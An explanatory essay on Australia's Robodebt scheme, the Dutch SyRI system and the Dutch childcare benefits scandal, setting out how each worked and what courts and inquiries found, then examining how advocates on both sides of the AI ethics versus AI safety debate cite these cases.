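# Robodebt and SyRI as evidence in the dispute between AI ethics and AI safety

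## What happened in Robodebt, SyRI and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, and who argues about them?

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019 and billed people on social benefits for debts calculated by averaging their annual income. SyRI (System Risk Indication) was a Dutch system that linked government records to flag people for possible fraud; a court halted it in 2020. In the separate Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and told them to repay their allowances. Researchers treat all three as examples of the digital welfare state, meaning the use of data and automated systems to assess, pay, police and sanction people on social benefits.

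People who work on AI policy disagree about whether to prioritize the harm that automated systems already do or the catastrophe that far more capable AI might cause. Both sides cite these cases, though their dispute has little to do with welfare itself. Whether they cite them fairly depends on details that short summaries tend to omit, especially what the software computed and what the people running it did with the result.

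### Robodebt: from a data match to a debt

Australia pays unemployment benefit every fortnight. During the Robodebt years, recipients told the Department of Human Services what they had earned each fortnight, and the department reduced that fortnight's payment accordingly. Employers separately reported each worker's total pay to the Australian Taxation Office, and did not have to specify the period it covered more precisely than the financial year.

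The department had compared these two sets of figures for years before Robodebt. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, later reconstructed how the practice changed, and *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces the commission's overview at length. Under the older practice, when the figures didn't match, an officer reviewed the file manually, contacted the recipient and, if the gap remained, required the employer to provide more detailed pay records. The department reviewed about 20,000 files a year this way, choosing those where an overpayment looked most likely and the gap was largest.

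Robodebt kept the match and dropped most of the review. The first plan covered 866,857 mismatches from the financial years 2010–11 to 2012–13, and the government later extended the scheme as far as 2017–18. Ministers expected the budget package that contained it to save A$1.7 billion over five years, most of it from this one measure. The procedure went roughly like this:

1. The department obtained from the tax office the pay that a person's employers had reported, and the software compared it with what the person had declared.
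2. Where the figures differed, the department wrote to the person and told them to explain the difference online.
3. If the person did not reply, gave an explanation that the department did not accept, or simply agreed with the employer's total, the software spread that total evenly over the fortnights of the period under review.
4. For each fortnight in which the averaged amount was high enough to reduce the benefit, the department treated the person as overpaid and raised a debt.
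5. The department then recovered the money by cutting current benefit payments, arranging instalments, taking tax refunds or sending in debt collectors.

Income averaging, the third step, in its simplest form divides a year's income by 26 and treats the result as the person's earnings for each fortnight. The software actually divided the pay over whatever period the employer had given, which was often the whole financial year, even for someone who had worked only a few months of it.

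The old system had sometimes used averages, in limited circumstances and often with the recipient's agreement that the figure was about right. Robodebt made averaging the default. It also required recipients to prove that they did not owe a debt, where previously an officer had to establish that the debt existed before asking for the money. Recipients had to do this for periods going back as long as five years, although the department's website had told them that they needed to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had gone out of business, and some recipients did not want to tell a former boss that they had been on benefits.

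Many people also received bills after agreeing with the letter. They logged on, saw their employer's name and a correct total for the year, and confirmed it. Nobody warned them that the department would then use their confirmation to average the total and calculate a debt.

In pilots in 2015, only about 40 per cent of recipients contacted the department, so it had good reason to expect that averaging would decide most cases. By 27 January 2017, according to the department's figures, 99,404 people had debts based on averaged earnings, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online process. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 notices a week, equal to the number of files it had once reviewed in a year.

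Some debts were wrong because of programming faults. The software sometimes failed to match employers' names and counted the same earnings twice, and it sometimes deleted income that people had already declared. Better programmers could have fixed those faults, but averaging was a flaw in the design. The Social Security Act bases entitlement on a person's actual income in each fortnight, so that people get help in the fortnights when they earn little or nothing.

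### A worked example

A person might earn A$26,000 in the first 13 fortnights of the 2017–18 financial year, then lose their job and have no income for the remaining 13. During those fortnights they draw Newstart Allowance, the main unemployment benefit at the time. Each fortnight they truthfully report nil earnings and receive the full payment they are entitled to.

The employer reported A$26,000 for the year. Averaging converts this to A$1,000 every fortnight, including the 13 in which the person earned nothing. The software then applies the income test to this average instead of the person's actual fortnightly earnings.

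The test had three bands. A recipient could earn A$104 a fortnight (the "free area") and lose no benefit. Each dollar between A$104 and A$254 reduced the payment by 50 cents, and each dollar above A$254 reduced it by 60 cents. These rates applied from July 2016 to June 2020, according to the official schedule in Guides to Social Policy Law's *Historical unemployment (including JSP), sickness benefit & SA income test*. So the supposed overpayment in each fortnight is:

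0.50 × (254 − 104) + 0.60 × (1,000 − 254) = 75.00 + 447.60 = A$522.60

Over 13 fortnights that comes to A$6,793.80, although the person owes nothing. If the department added its 10 per cent penalty, which officials called a "recovery fee", the demand would rise to A$7,473.18.

The reduction could not exceed the benefit, which YourLifeChoices lists as A$538.80 a fortnight for a single adult without children from 20 September 2017. By the department's calculation, this person had therefore been entitled to only A$16.20 a fortnight while out of work with no income. If the average had been A$1,027 or more, the department would have calculated no entitlement and asked for the whole benefit back. For debts from before March 2014, when most recipients had a free area of A$62 and a second threshold of A$250, the same A$1,000 would have produced a larger reduction of A$544, limited to the benefit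 actually paid.

This example assumes that the employer did not give the true dates of the job. If it had, the software would have put A$2,000 into each of the 13 working fortnights and nothing into the rest, and no debt would have appeared.

Averaging could still produce false debts when the dates were correct. Suppose a casual worker is employed all year and earns A$1,600 in one fortnight and nothing in the next. The average is A$800. For the fortnight without earnings, when the worker rightly drew the full benefit, the same formula yields an overpayment of A$402.60. The error arises because averaging moves income from fortnights when a person drew little or no benefit to fortnights when they needed it.

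Many recipients had uneven earnings, according to figures in Austaxpolicy. Among those whose income varied, more than 90 per cent had periods when it differed from their own average by over A$100 a fortnight, and more than 80 per cent had periods when it differed by over A$200. People also moved on and off the benefit constantly. About 783,000 were receiving Newstart at the start of 2015–16, and during the year some 500,000 joined and 325,000 left. The method worked only for people with steady pay all year, so it was a bad fit for this population, and the department held earnings reports that would have shown this.

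Robodebt was very simple software. It applied a fixed rule consisting of a division, a comparison and an income test that Parliament had written. It did not learn from data or estimate anyone's probability of fraud. Anyone who calls it an AI failure is using "AI" very broadly, and some of the people who cite it can fairly be criticised for this. The Royal Commission did connect Robodebt to AI, but as a warning about the future. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* reports the commission's concern that programs using more sophisticated AI could have even more disastrous effects, because of the speed and scale of deployment and because their failures would be harder to trace. The commissioner also thought that automation "done well" could improve government services.

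### The people and the sums

The most recent official count is in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the Federal Court judgment approving the latest settlement (Beach, 2026). The judge put the Commonwealth's unlawfully asserted debts at no less than A$1.763 billion, against about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,070 each. The government collected about A$751 million of this from about 381,000 people.

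*Robodebt* (Clarke, Michael and Abbas, 2023), a case study of the scheme as an information system, quotes the Royal Commission's slightly lower figures of A$746 million reimbursed and A$1.751 billion in alleged debts written off. It also reports that the department sent letters to more than a million current and former recipients. The Prime Minister of Australia's 2023 statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, gives the number of victims as "more than 500,000". Much of the variation comes from counting different groups, since some people received letters but no debt, and others never paid the debts they were given. The court's 433,000 is the figure to use for wrongful debts.

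Within months of Robodebt's full rollout, newspapers were reporting on families who received debt notices at Christmas and a young man who had taken his own life. Beach accepted that many deaths connected to a Robodebt have been documented, and the 2026 settlement includes a category for people close to those who died.

The scheme also lost money. The promised saving was A$1.7 billion, but Clarke and colleagues estimate a net cost of about A$3 billion. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

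### The concession, the inquiry and the settlements

By the end of 2016, journalists and welfare groups were criticising the averaging as inaccurate and possibly unlawful. The department paused the scheme in January 2017 to make repairs. It resumed after the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against government agencies, concluded in April that the scheme complied with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) traces the end of the scheme to September 2019, when the Solicitor-General, a senior legal adviser to the government, advised that aspects of the averaging did not comply with social security legislation. In-house lawyers had been giving officials similar advice since 2014.

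Two months later the Commonwealth conceded a test case in the Federal Court. Deanna Amato, a former student, had challenged a debt based on averaged income, and the government agreed to orders declaring the demand invalid. It conceded before trial, and the orders concerned only her debt, although the reasoning applied to every debt of the same kind. The Prime Minister's statement that the court found the whole scheme unlawful in late 2019 is therefore slightly imprecise. In the same month as the concession, the government announced that it would stop raising debts solely on averaged income. In 2020 it decided to cancel the debts already raised that way and refund the money.

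A class action had also begun in November 2019. In June 2021 the court approved its first settlement, of A$112 million including legal costs. According to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*, the settlement paid group members interest on money the government had wrongly held, and the Commonwealth consented to declarations that some of its decisions were invalid.

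After a change of government, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) took evidence for most of a year. Commissioner Catherine Holmes delivered her report on 7 July 2023. She called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", and made 57 recommendations, two of them on automated decision-making. She referred six people, including a former minister and several senior officials, to the National Anti-Corruption Commission in a sealed chapter.

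The National Anti-Corruption Commission reported on 11 March 2026 that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Mark Withnell, a general manager in the Department of Human Services, had intentionally misled officials of another department while they were preparing the proposal for Cabinet in 2015, and that Serena Wilson, of the Department of Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared the other four of corrupt conduct. The Commission made its findings on the balance of probabilities, the civil standard of proof, and referred neither case for prosecution because key admissions made to it are not admissible in a criminal trial.

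The class action also reopened, because documents that the Royal Commission made public supported a new claim of misfeasance in public office. That claim requires, among other things, that an official knew the conduct was unlawful or was recklessly indifferent to whether it was. On 23 June 2026 Beach set aside the operative orders of the 2021 settlement and approved a new one of up to A$548.5 million, on top of the A$112 million already paid. The new settlement provides A$475 million for compensation, up to A$60 million for running the payment scheme and A$13.5 million for legal costs.

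About 125,000 people had registered for a share by then, The New Daily reported. People from whom the government took money can choose a fixed A$1,750 without proving any loss. Those who never paid can claim A$1,000 if they show that the debt caused them harm. Anyone with a larger claim can ask for an individual assessment, which takes longer. The last payments should arrive by the end of July 2028. Beach called the scheme "a fiasco in public administration", but he was approving a settlement. No court has tried the misfeasance claim, and his judgment did not find ministers or officials liable for it.

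### SyRI

Robodebt produced debts. SyRI produced names, of people whom officials might then decide to investigate.

Dutch legislation authorised SyRI in 2014. A municipality could form a partnership with national bodies, such as the tax authority, the benefit agencies and the labour inspectorate, and ask the Minister of Social Affairs to run SyRI on an area the partners chose. The legislation allowed them to link 17 categories of data, including records of work, tax, property, housing, education, pensions, debts, benefits, permits and past sanctions, and whether a person had health insurance.

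The Intelligence Bureau (*Inlichtingenbureau*), which exchanges data for municipalities, collected the files and replaced names and identity numbers with codes. It ran the linked files through a risk model, a set of indicators that officials associated with fraud or error. An indicator might be a contradiction between two records, such as a housing benefit claim for an address where the claimant was not registered. When the indicators together pointed to a raised risk, the bureau turned the codes back into names and passed the names to the labour inspectorate. Analysts there made a second selection and issued risk reports.

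A risk report marked a person or company as worth investigating. It did not itself stop a payment or create a debt; an official still had to open an inquiry and find something. The authorities could keep the report in a register for up to two years and had no duty to notify the people listed, so someone could be in the register and never have a chance to object.

The partners used SyRI in Eindhoven, Capelle aan den IJssel, Rotterdam and Haarlem, in several cases on particular neighbourhoods with social problems. The choice of neighbourhoods later mattered in court. If officials look for fraud only where poor people and migrants live, they will find it only there, and a model that performs well by its own measures can still single out those residents.

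A coalition of civil rights organisations, joined by the trade union federation FNV and two well-known writers, sued the Dutch state. The Hague District Court decided the case on 5 February 2020 under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. A state may interfere with that right only if the law provides for the interference and it is necessary in a democratic society for one of several listed aims, including the country's economic well-being.

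The judges accepted that fighting benefit fraud is a legitimate aim and that the state may use new technology to pursue it. But they found the legislation disproportionate because it did not strike a fair balance between the system's benefits and its intrusion into the lives of everyone whose records it used, most of whom nobody suspected of anything. They objected mainly to the secrecy. The state had refused to disclose the risk model or its indicators, arguing that people might change their behaviour to avoid detection. As a result, neither the people affected nor the court could check how the software arrived at a report, or whether the safeguards against discrimination worked. The court ruled that the SyRI provisions had no binding effect, and the government did not appeal.

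The secrecy also makes it hard to say exactly what kind of software SyRI was. The state told the court that it used fixed indicators and no self-learning methods. The judges could not verify this, and they noted that the legislation allowed more advanced techniques. The best available description is that SyRI used risk indicators chosen by officials, but this relies on the state's account.

The judges found a risk of discrimination that they could not assess. They did not find that SyRI had discriminated or had wrongly flagged any particular person, though people sometimes suggest the ruling went further. The judgment is strong evidence about transparency in automated government, but it provides little evidence about error rates and no count of victims.

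### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The number of victims that people often have in mind comes from the childcare case. The Dutch tax authority pays working parents an allowance towards the cost of childcare. It pays in advance, based on estimated income and hours, and settles the account after the year ends. A much-publicised fraud in 2013, in which a criminal network brought in Bulgarians to claim allowances, led politicians to demand tougher enforcement.

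From 2013 the tax authority used what it called a risk classification model to choose which applications to check. Officials trained the model on past applications that they had marked as correct or incorrect, and it learned which combinations of characteristics went with incorrect ones. It gave each new application a risk score, and the highest-scoring applications went to an official for manual review. Amnesty International, in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), criticised the fact that these officials received no information about why an application had scored so high.

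One of the characteristics was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In July 2020, the Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. A foreign parent must have the right residence status to receive the allowance, but the tax authority could have checked that status directly, without using nationality. The regulator also faulted it for keeping records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities, which had no bearing on entitlement. It later fined the tax authority €2.75 million.

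Parents could also lose their allowances without the model scoring them. A special anti-fraud team investigated childminding agencies and stopped the allowances of the parents who used them, often before it had evidence against any individual family.

An all-or-nothing repayment rule turned a check into a disaster. Parents had to pay part of the childcare cost themselves. If they could not prove that they had paid their whole share, or if some other document was missing, the tax authority held that they were entitled to nothing for the year and had to return the full allowance. For example, a mother who received €9,000 and could not show that she had paid the last €300 of her contribution would owe the full €9,000, whereas a proportionate rule would reduce her allowance by a small amount. Families with several children in childcare for several years could owe tens of thousands of euros, and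 if officials labelled the error intentional or grossly negligent, the family lost the right to an affordable instalment plan.

The Council of State, the country's highest court for most administrative disputes, upheld this reading of the law for years, until it ruled in October 2019 that the tax authority could take account of what parents had actually paid. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), which blamed ministers, parliament, the tax authority and the administrative judges. Mark Rutte's government resigned in January 2021, and the state promised each recognised victim at least €30,000.

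The algorithm used nationality to select people for checks, so some were checked first because they were foreigners. That was wrong in itself, but a model without that flaw would still have referred parents to officials who took back a year's money over a missing receipt. People who cite the scandal as a case of biased AI are right about the bias, but they tend to leave out the repayment rule, which caused most of the financial damage and which people had written and judges had approved.

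SyRI and the model used in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal were separate systems, though writers often confuse them, especially in English. The labour inspectorate and its partners ran SyRI on selected areas under legislation specific to it, and the Hague court's human rights judgment of February 2020 concerned that system. The tax authority ran the childcare model on applications for a single allowance, and the Data Protection Authority ruled on its use of nationality. Writers who confuse the two say that SyRI accused the parents, or that the court struck down the childcare algorithm. These errors affect the argument over AI because they attribute tens of thousands of proven victims to SyRI, which nobody has shown it had, and wrongly present the human rights judgment as a ruling on the childcare model.

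### The two sides of the dispute

In this dispute, "AI ethics" refers to the researchers and campaigners who give priority to the harms that existing automated systems do to people. "AI safety" refers to those who give priority to preventing catastrophe from more capable AI. Many people care about both, and both terms have wider meanings elsewhere.

The dispute began before 2023, but three texts from that spring made it public. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the businessman Elon Musk, asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They mentioned propaganda and lost jobs, as well as the danger of humanity losing control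 of its civilisation.

The letter cited in support *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a critique of large language models as systems that string words together without reference to meaning. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the paper, objected within days. They considered the letter's "powerful digital minds" imaginary and wrote that the harms of so-called AI are real and present and follow from the acts of people and companies. They listed the exploitation of workers, the taking of data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power, and called for regulation to make companies open about their systems and accountable for them.

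On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, two founders of modern machine learning, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

Robodebt and SyRI do not appear in any of the three texts. Other people brought the welfare cases into the dispute, in support of both sides.

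## How do critics of digital welfare use the cases to argue for putting present harms first?

Critics of automated welfare were citing Robodebt and SyRI well before the quarrel of 2023. An early and prominent critic was Philip Alston, an international lawyer who was then the UN Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights, an independent expert role. He made much of the argument that campaigners later repeated, but he did not compare welfare automation with extreme AI risk. Campaigners added that comparison, turning a complaint about welfare policy into an argument about what AI policy should put first.

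### Alston's report and his brief on SyRI

Alston, in *Extreme poverty and human rights* (2019), warned the UN General Assembly that governments risked stumbling "zombie-like, into a digital welfare dystopia". His survey covered systems worldwide, with submissions from 34 countries, so he gave Robodebt and SyRI only a few lines each. He named Robodebt among systems whose errors had caused major problems for large numbers of people. About a month before the Commonwealth conceded the Amato case, he wrote that Australia had used data-matching to send out "vast numbers of debt notices with very high error rates". He also listed Robodebt and SyRI among systems that governments had launched without making sure they were legal, including SyRI because it had at first lacked a legal basis. He cited SyRI again to support his view that governments often exaggerate welfare fraud.

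Alston thought such systems kept going wrong for political reasons. He found that digitisation, which governments present as neutral and efficient, often comes with smaller budgets, stricter conditions and harsher penalties. Claimants have to prove to the state that they deserve help, although the state should be accountable to them. People on benefits have little power to refuse, so governments impose things on them that better-off citizens would never accept. A government that links enough records will also find inconsistencies to hold against people, even though many come from confusion or complicated rules.

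He concluded that these technologies "reflect political choices made by humans", so governments could choose differently. He wanted them to bind technology companies to human rights law, keep a non-digital option for every service, and involve the people who use welfare systems in designing them. He also thought technology could greatly improve welfare, and complained that hardly anyone was working on that. Robodebt fits his account closely, including the demand for payslips from five years earlier, though he did not discuss the scheme in detail.

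Alston also complained that the digital welfare state was neglected, but he blamed different groups from the ones campaigners later named. He wrote that technologists were preoccupied with savings and fraud detection, and that welfare specialists treated technology as a separate subject. Human rights lawyers who studied technology concentrated on surveillance, privacy and discrimination. In his 2019 account, then, the digital welfare state was losing attention to other present-day harms, and he did not mention extinction.

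In September 2019, a month before the report, he sent the Hague court hearing the SyRI case a brief as *amicus curiae*, someone who is not a party to a case but offers the judges help with it. He argued that SyRI posed "significant potential threats to human rights, in particular for the poorest in society", as quoted by the American Society of International Law (ASIL). He also told the court that the system appeared to discriminate against poor people and minorities, according to DutchNews.nl's *UN rapporteur criticises Dutch system to identify social security fraud* (2019).

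Christiaan van Veen, who worked with Alston on both documents, attended the hearing that October and described it in the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice's *Profiling the Poor in the Dutch Welfare State* (2019). The judges pressed the state on why it used SyRI in poor neighbourhoods. They remarked that many people in Bloemendaal, one of the richest Dutch municipalities, enjoy classical concerts, while many people in a "problem neighbourhood" receive benefits, and asked why receiving benefits justified using SyRI. The state's lawyer admitted that the authorities usually had no specific evidence of more fraud in those neighbourhoods and considered a higher share of residents on benefits enough reason to use SyRI there.

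The lawyer also defended keeping the risk indicators secret, citing an earlier pilot that had compared benefit records with water consumption to catch couples who claimed to live alone. Some of the audience snickered when he said that people might leave their taps running if they knew officials looked at water use.

The judges referred to Alston's brief when they concluded that targeting neighbourhoods might lead to unjustified exclusion, discrimination and stigma, according to OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states*. In a statement in Scoop's *Landmark ruling by Dutch court stops govt spying attempts* (2020), Alston called the ruling "a clear victory" and said that courts had hardly ever stopped a welfare technology on human rights grounds before.

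Both Alston ("potential threats") and the court ("may lead") wrote cautiously because the state's secrecy prevented anyone from measuring the danger. Later campaigners therefore had no victims of SyRI to point to, which may be one reason they rarely mention the system.

### The argument in five steps

The UK held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, focusing mainly on the most advanced AI systems. The week before, the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, had warned that humanity could lose control of AI and had also praised AI as a way to "clamp down on benefit fraudsters". People who had spent years documenting what anti-fraud software does to claimants found it hard to ignore that he had said both, and several of the texts below respond to this. Others respond to the pause letter of March 2023.

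None of them sets out the whole argument. Assembled from the pieces, it goes like this:

1. Automated systems have already done serious harm, and the harm is documented.
2. The causes are institutional. They lie in what governments and companies chose to do, and the sophistication of the software has little to do with them.
3. Attention and money for AI policy are limited, so what goes to extreme risk is lost to present harms.
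4. Extreme risk from AI is speculative.
5. Governments should therefore deal with present harms first.

The argument depends on its second premise, that the trouble lies in ministries. Without it, someone could reply that research on controlling very capable AI will eventually fix welfare software too, so nobody needs to choose. If the trouble does lie in ministries, that research won't fix it. The third premise, that attention and money are limited, matters just as much, because governments could otherwise do both.

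### Which harms the campaigners cite

On the first day of the summit, Damini Satija, who headed Amnesty International's Algorithmic Accountability Lab, pointed to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and its effects on racial minorities. She also cited the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, which she said had unfairly singled out disabled people for fraud investigations. She asked where the government had acknowledged such harms, and called for regulation centred on the people affected.

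Two months later, in January 2024, Human Rights Watch used the same Dutch case in *The Algorithms Too Few People Are Talking About*, first published by the legal site Lawfare. The article also discusses Universal Credit, the UK's main benefit for working-age people, whose means-testing algorithm tends to miscalculate income and leave families short of money for food and rent. Human Rights Watch puts the number of wrongly accused Dutch parents at up to 26,000 and blames "a flawed algorithm", an explanation that leaves out the all-or-nothing repayment rule.

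Other campaigners used cases from other countries. In September 2023 New York University's Center for Human Rights and Global Justice and Amnesty held an online workshop for 50 people from civil society organisations. The Center's report on the workshop, *Co-creating a Shared Human Rights Agenda for AI Regulation*, appeared on 14 November. Its examples are Serbia, where a "social card" system had cut thousands of very poor people off from assistance, and Brazil, where public schools had used facial recognition on young children. Susannah Copson of the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch, writing in the newspaper City A.M. the day after the summit, chose the British welfare department's secret algorithms and the "A-level grading fiasco", in which an algorithm set British school-leavers' exam grades. Big Brother Watch reproduced her article as *We've had dangerous AI with us for decades*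 (2023).

Four organisations cited the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, British systems and several other cases to argue against an excessive focus on extreme risk. None of them mentioned SyRI or Robodebt. When someone cites "the Dutch case" as a reason to put present harms first, readers can usually assume they mean the childcare benefits scandal.

### Robodebt as proof that the problem is human

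The two texts that do use Robodebt both concern Australia and rely on the second premise. Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine, responded to the pause letter within days of its publication. It describes Robodebt's averaging as "about as far from intelligence as you can imagine" and uses this to argue that people caused the suffering, rather than a "powerful digital mind". In its account, they ran a crude calculation at great scale inside a bureaucracy that nobody could argue with, and declined to reduce the harm for political and professional reasons. It concludes that the real problems with advanced AI are "more human than machine".

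This answers the objection that Robodebt was not AI. If dividing by 26 could do this much damage, a system's intelligence is a poor guide to how dangerous it is in the hands of an unaccountable department. The example shows that software can do great harm without being capable, but the article then concludes, without an argument, that capable software adds no dangers of its own, which does not follow.

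Chris Dite made a related case in Jacobin's *AI Is Being Used to Attack the Working Poor* (2023), published the week after the Royal Commission reported. He wrote that Australian business and government had joined the "global chorus" of warnings about AI and humanity, while their actual use of algorithms was "less apocalyptic and more business-as-usual". In the full text, which an Indian newspaper reprinted as *AI Is Being Increasingly Used To Attack The Working Poor In Australia*, Dite conceded that Robodebt "did not technically involve AI". He added that after Robodebt's launch, the government asked its scientific research agency to build an AI that could do the job and learned that it wasn't possible.

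Dite treats Robodebt as one instance of a wider pattern. He discusses its private debt collectors, who earned commission on what they recovered, alongside warehouse workers who must pick goods at a pace set through their headsets and gig workers whose pay an algorithm can halve. He concludes that under capitalism, new technology reproduces old kinds of exploitation. He wrongly says that only a small fraction of a A$1.8 billion settlement reached the victims. Most of that sum was cancelled debt and refunds. He may have been thinking of the separate compensation, which was small at the time.

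Human Rights Watch has the best evidence for the second premise, from Arkansas. The state had begun using an algorithm instead of nurses to assess how much home care disabled and elderly people needed under Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes. At the same time, it cut the maximum from 56 hours a week to 46. Legal Aid of Arkansas successfully challenged the algorithm in 2017. The state then introduced another one, this time requiring health officials to check its results and change them where necessary, but arbitrary cuts continued. A 71-year-old woman who sued over the cut to her care said she had gone hungry and missed medical appointments.

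After Arkansas changed the software and added human checks, people continued to lose care they needed because the state still aimed to save money by cutting support. Kevin De Liban, the lawyer who brought the 2017 case, told Human Rights Watch that trying to fix an algorithm sometimes distracts from fixing the policy behind it. This is also a claim about distraction, but here the distraction is technical repair. It would count against a good deal of work on algorithmic bias, much of which belongs to the AI ethics side.

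### Attention, money and speculation

More than 100 organisations and individuals, including Amnesty and Big Brother Watch, wrote to Sunak before the summit. In their letter, quoted in Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’*, they called the event "overly focused on speculation about the remote 'existential risks'" of systems built by the companies that wanted to shape the rules. For millions of people, they wrote, the harms are "felt in the here and now", by workers fired by an algorithm or borrowers profiled by postcode. The letter mentions no welfare case. Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group, which helped to organise the letter, made the connection in a separate comment, saying that the talk of apocalypse ignored public bodies that were already exposing citizens to error and bias "on a massive scale".

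The workshop participants likewise said that existential threats had dominated the public debate and supplied the momentum for regulation, while severe harms across public services received less notice. They added that regulators were concentrating on AI made and sold by private companies and had paid less attention to governments' own use of it. Worry about extinction does not obviously explain this second gap. Governments have always been reluctant to restrain themselves, and a debate with no mention of superintelligence might also have neglected their use of AI.

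Amnesty published two versions of Satija's statement. In the longer one, she says that the summit must not follow speculative talk of existential threats "at the expense of" people who suffer the sharpest effects of AI today. With that phrase, she asserts the third premise. The version from Amnesty International UK omits the phrase and so only criticizes the summit's agenda, a criticism that can be true even if the agenda took nothing away from people working on present harms.

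All these writers treated attention as the scarce resource. None of them claimed in 2023 or early 2024 that money for work on present harms had gone to extreme risk instead, although they could have cited the £100 million that Sunak was boasting of for a taskforce on the safety of AI models. They also didn't measure the loss of attention. They observed that extreme risk was prominent and present harms were not, and inferred that the first had crowded out the second.

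The critics' tone varies a lot on the fourth premise, and Information Age is the harshest. Its writer attributes the pause letter to longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh most in our decisions, and regards fear of runaway AI as rooted in science fiction. The article also quotes Roger Clarke, a co-author of the Robodebt case study, who calls the idea of humanlike machine intelligence "a dangerous distraction" when it comes to practical applications. Human Rights Watch only asks policymakers not to let "speculation" about existential risk distract them.

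Sunak had already given the standard reply when he told an audience at the Royal Society that existential risk was nothing to lose sleep over at present, but that the consequences would be "incredibly serious" if it materialised. On this view, a speculative risk can still be worth spending on, just as a house can be worth insuring. The critics' conclusion follows from the fourth premise only if they add a premise about how unlikely a disaster must be before a government can reasonably leave it until later, and none of them added one in 2023.

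Copson wants the government to start with present harms, but she doesn't dismiss existential threats, so even someone very worried about extinction could accept her recommendation. She writes that these threats are "of course serious issues" and that safeguarding future AI is a key challenge. She compares worrying about future AI while ignoring current problems to shutting the barn door after the horse has bolted. She also argues that the best protection against any AI threat is existing human rights and data protection law, and the government that hosted the summit was pushing a bill through Parliament that would weaken it.

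The texts therefore share less than their similar wording suggests:

| Source | Cases named | Premises asserted | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alston, 2019 | Robodebt, SyRI, many others | 1, 2 | Bring welfare technology under human rights law |
| Information Age, 2023 | Robodebt | 1, 2, 3 (attention), 4 | Look at the people and companies behind the systems |
| Dite, 2023 | Robodebt | 1, 2 | New technology serves old forms of exploitation |
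| Amnesty International, 2023 | Dutch childcare benefits, UK disability investigations | 1, 2, 3 (attention), 4 | Regulate for the people already affected |
| Big Brother Watch, 2023 | UK welfare algorithms, exam grading | 1, 3 (attention) | Start with present threats and keep existing legal protections |
| Center for Human Rights and Global Justice, 2023 | Serbia, Brazil | 1, 3 (attention) | Regulate governments' own use of AI |
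| Human Rights Watch, 2024 | Universal Credit, Dutch childcare benefits, Arkansas | 1, 2, 3 (attention), 4 | Ban the worst uses and question the policies behind the rest |

Alston and Dite do not rank present harms against extreme risk. The workshop participants said that present harms were neglected and needed urgent action, which is compatible with also doing a great deal about extreme risk. Copson, Satija and the writer in Information Age come closest to saying that present harms should come first, but of these three, only the Information Age writer relies on Robodebt or SyRI.

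### The position since 2025

By early 2025 some of the same campaigners had dropped the comparison. Before the next big summit, in Paris, Banerji and Satija (2025) wrote *AI as Double Speak for Austerity* for Amnesty, about welfare systems in Serbia, Denmark, Sweden and France. They argued that governments were using the promise of efficiency to disguise budget cuts, and did not mention existential risk.

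AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates automated decision-making, by contrast addressed the philosophy directly. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say that they take long-term risks seriously and that future people matter. They raise three objections to treating artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system with cognitive abilities as general as a human's, as the sole focus of policy.

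The first objection is to determinism. People who treat AGI as inevitable treat a choice societies could make as already settled, which leaves only the question of how to make AGI safe. The second objection is to false precision. Longtermists multiply the probability of a catastrophe by the value of everything it would destroy. Information Age cites an estimate of 10²³ possible future people in our region of the universe. Cutting the risk of losing that future by one in a billion would then be worth 10¹⁴ lives, over ten thousand times the number of people alive today. Robodebt's 433,000 victims would be negligible by comparison. Yet the probability in this calculation is a personal judgment about an unprecedented event, not an observed frequency like that of heads in coin tosses.

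Their third objection is that the method only looks neutral. Nearly everyone agrees that extinction would be bad, so preventing it seems to take no sides. But a right not to be wrongly accused by one's government is not a quantity, and in a framework that only adds up quantities, something larger will always override it. Loi and colleagues think this is why work on present and long-term risks, which could in principle inform each other, so often ends in conflict. They also suspect that longtermists neglect dangers with complicated causes. For instance, human rights violations might erode democracy until countries can no longer cooperate against a real threat to survival.

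This is an argument about how to weigh a speculative risk, which the campaign texts of 2023 lacked. It works best against people whose case depends on enormous numbers of future lives. Loi and colleagues themselves mention an estimate of about 5 per cent for the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070. If such a catastrophe killed everyone, the expected loss among the 8 billion people now alive would be about 400 million, without counting future people. Their only objection to someone who accepts the 5 per cent estimate is that it is a subjective guess.

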